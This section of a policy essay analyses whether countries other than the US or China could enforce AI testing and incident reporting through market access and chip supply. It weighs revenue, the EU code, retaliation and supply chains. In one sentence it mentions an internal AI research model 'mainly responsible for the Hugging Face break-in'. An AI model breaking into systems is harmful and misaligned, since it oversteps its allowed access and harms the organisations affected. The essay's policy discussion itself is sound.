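### A framework without the United States or China

If the United States stayed out and the EU, Britain, Japan and a few dozen other countries went ahead, those countries might still have leverage over American companies through access to their customers and the supply of chips.

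The customers matter more. The United States produces about 26% of the world's economic output and China about 17%, so most of the world economy could in principle take part without either of them. If an American developer had $50 billion in annual revenue, $10 billion of it from countries in the framework, and testing and reporting cost $100 million a year, it would be spending 1% of its revenue from those countries and would almost certainly comply. If the framework instead required it to stop training its next model, it would probably leave those countries rather than risk falling behind in its other markets, which are worth $40 billion a year.

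Europe's experience supports the first half of this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code in 2025, even though the Trump administration disliked European regulation of American technology companies. Meta refused to sign, which shows the limits of a voluntary code, but it still has to obey EU law to offer its models there.

Governments could also use market access to cover unreleased models, by requiring any company that sells AI in their country to report serious incidents involving any of its models. A law that applied only to models on sale would miss internal research models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants countries to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute,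 campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, but governments could use the same threat to enforce a modest reporting rule.

This plan has some serious problems. A country that shuts out a leading model also deprives its own hospitals and businesses of it. Restricting market access does little about open-weight models. The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Barbados could not withstand that alone, and even the EU might hesitate.

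Control over chip supplies gives other governments less leverage over the United States than it might seem. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory that the leading chips depend on. Taiwan makes the chips, but it is not a UN member and could not join a UN treaty in the usual way. The most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML use light sources built in California, and American export law applies to many foreign products that contain American technology. Most of these governments also rely on the United States for their defence. They seem very unlikely to cut off American companies, and data centres already built would keep running if they did.

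If China alone stayed out, the framework would cover most of the known computing power and the main chip designer. But Chinese open-weight models would still be available to everyone, and American companies would complain that the rules helped their rivals, so the United States would probably not accept strict limits for long. If the United States alone stayed out, the framework would cover China's 15% of the known computing power but not most frontier AI.

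A framework without the United States could therefore get companies to submit to tests and report incidents if enough large markets joined, but it could not stop a training run there.
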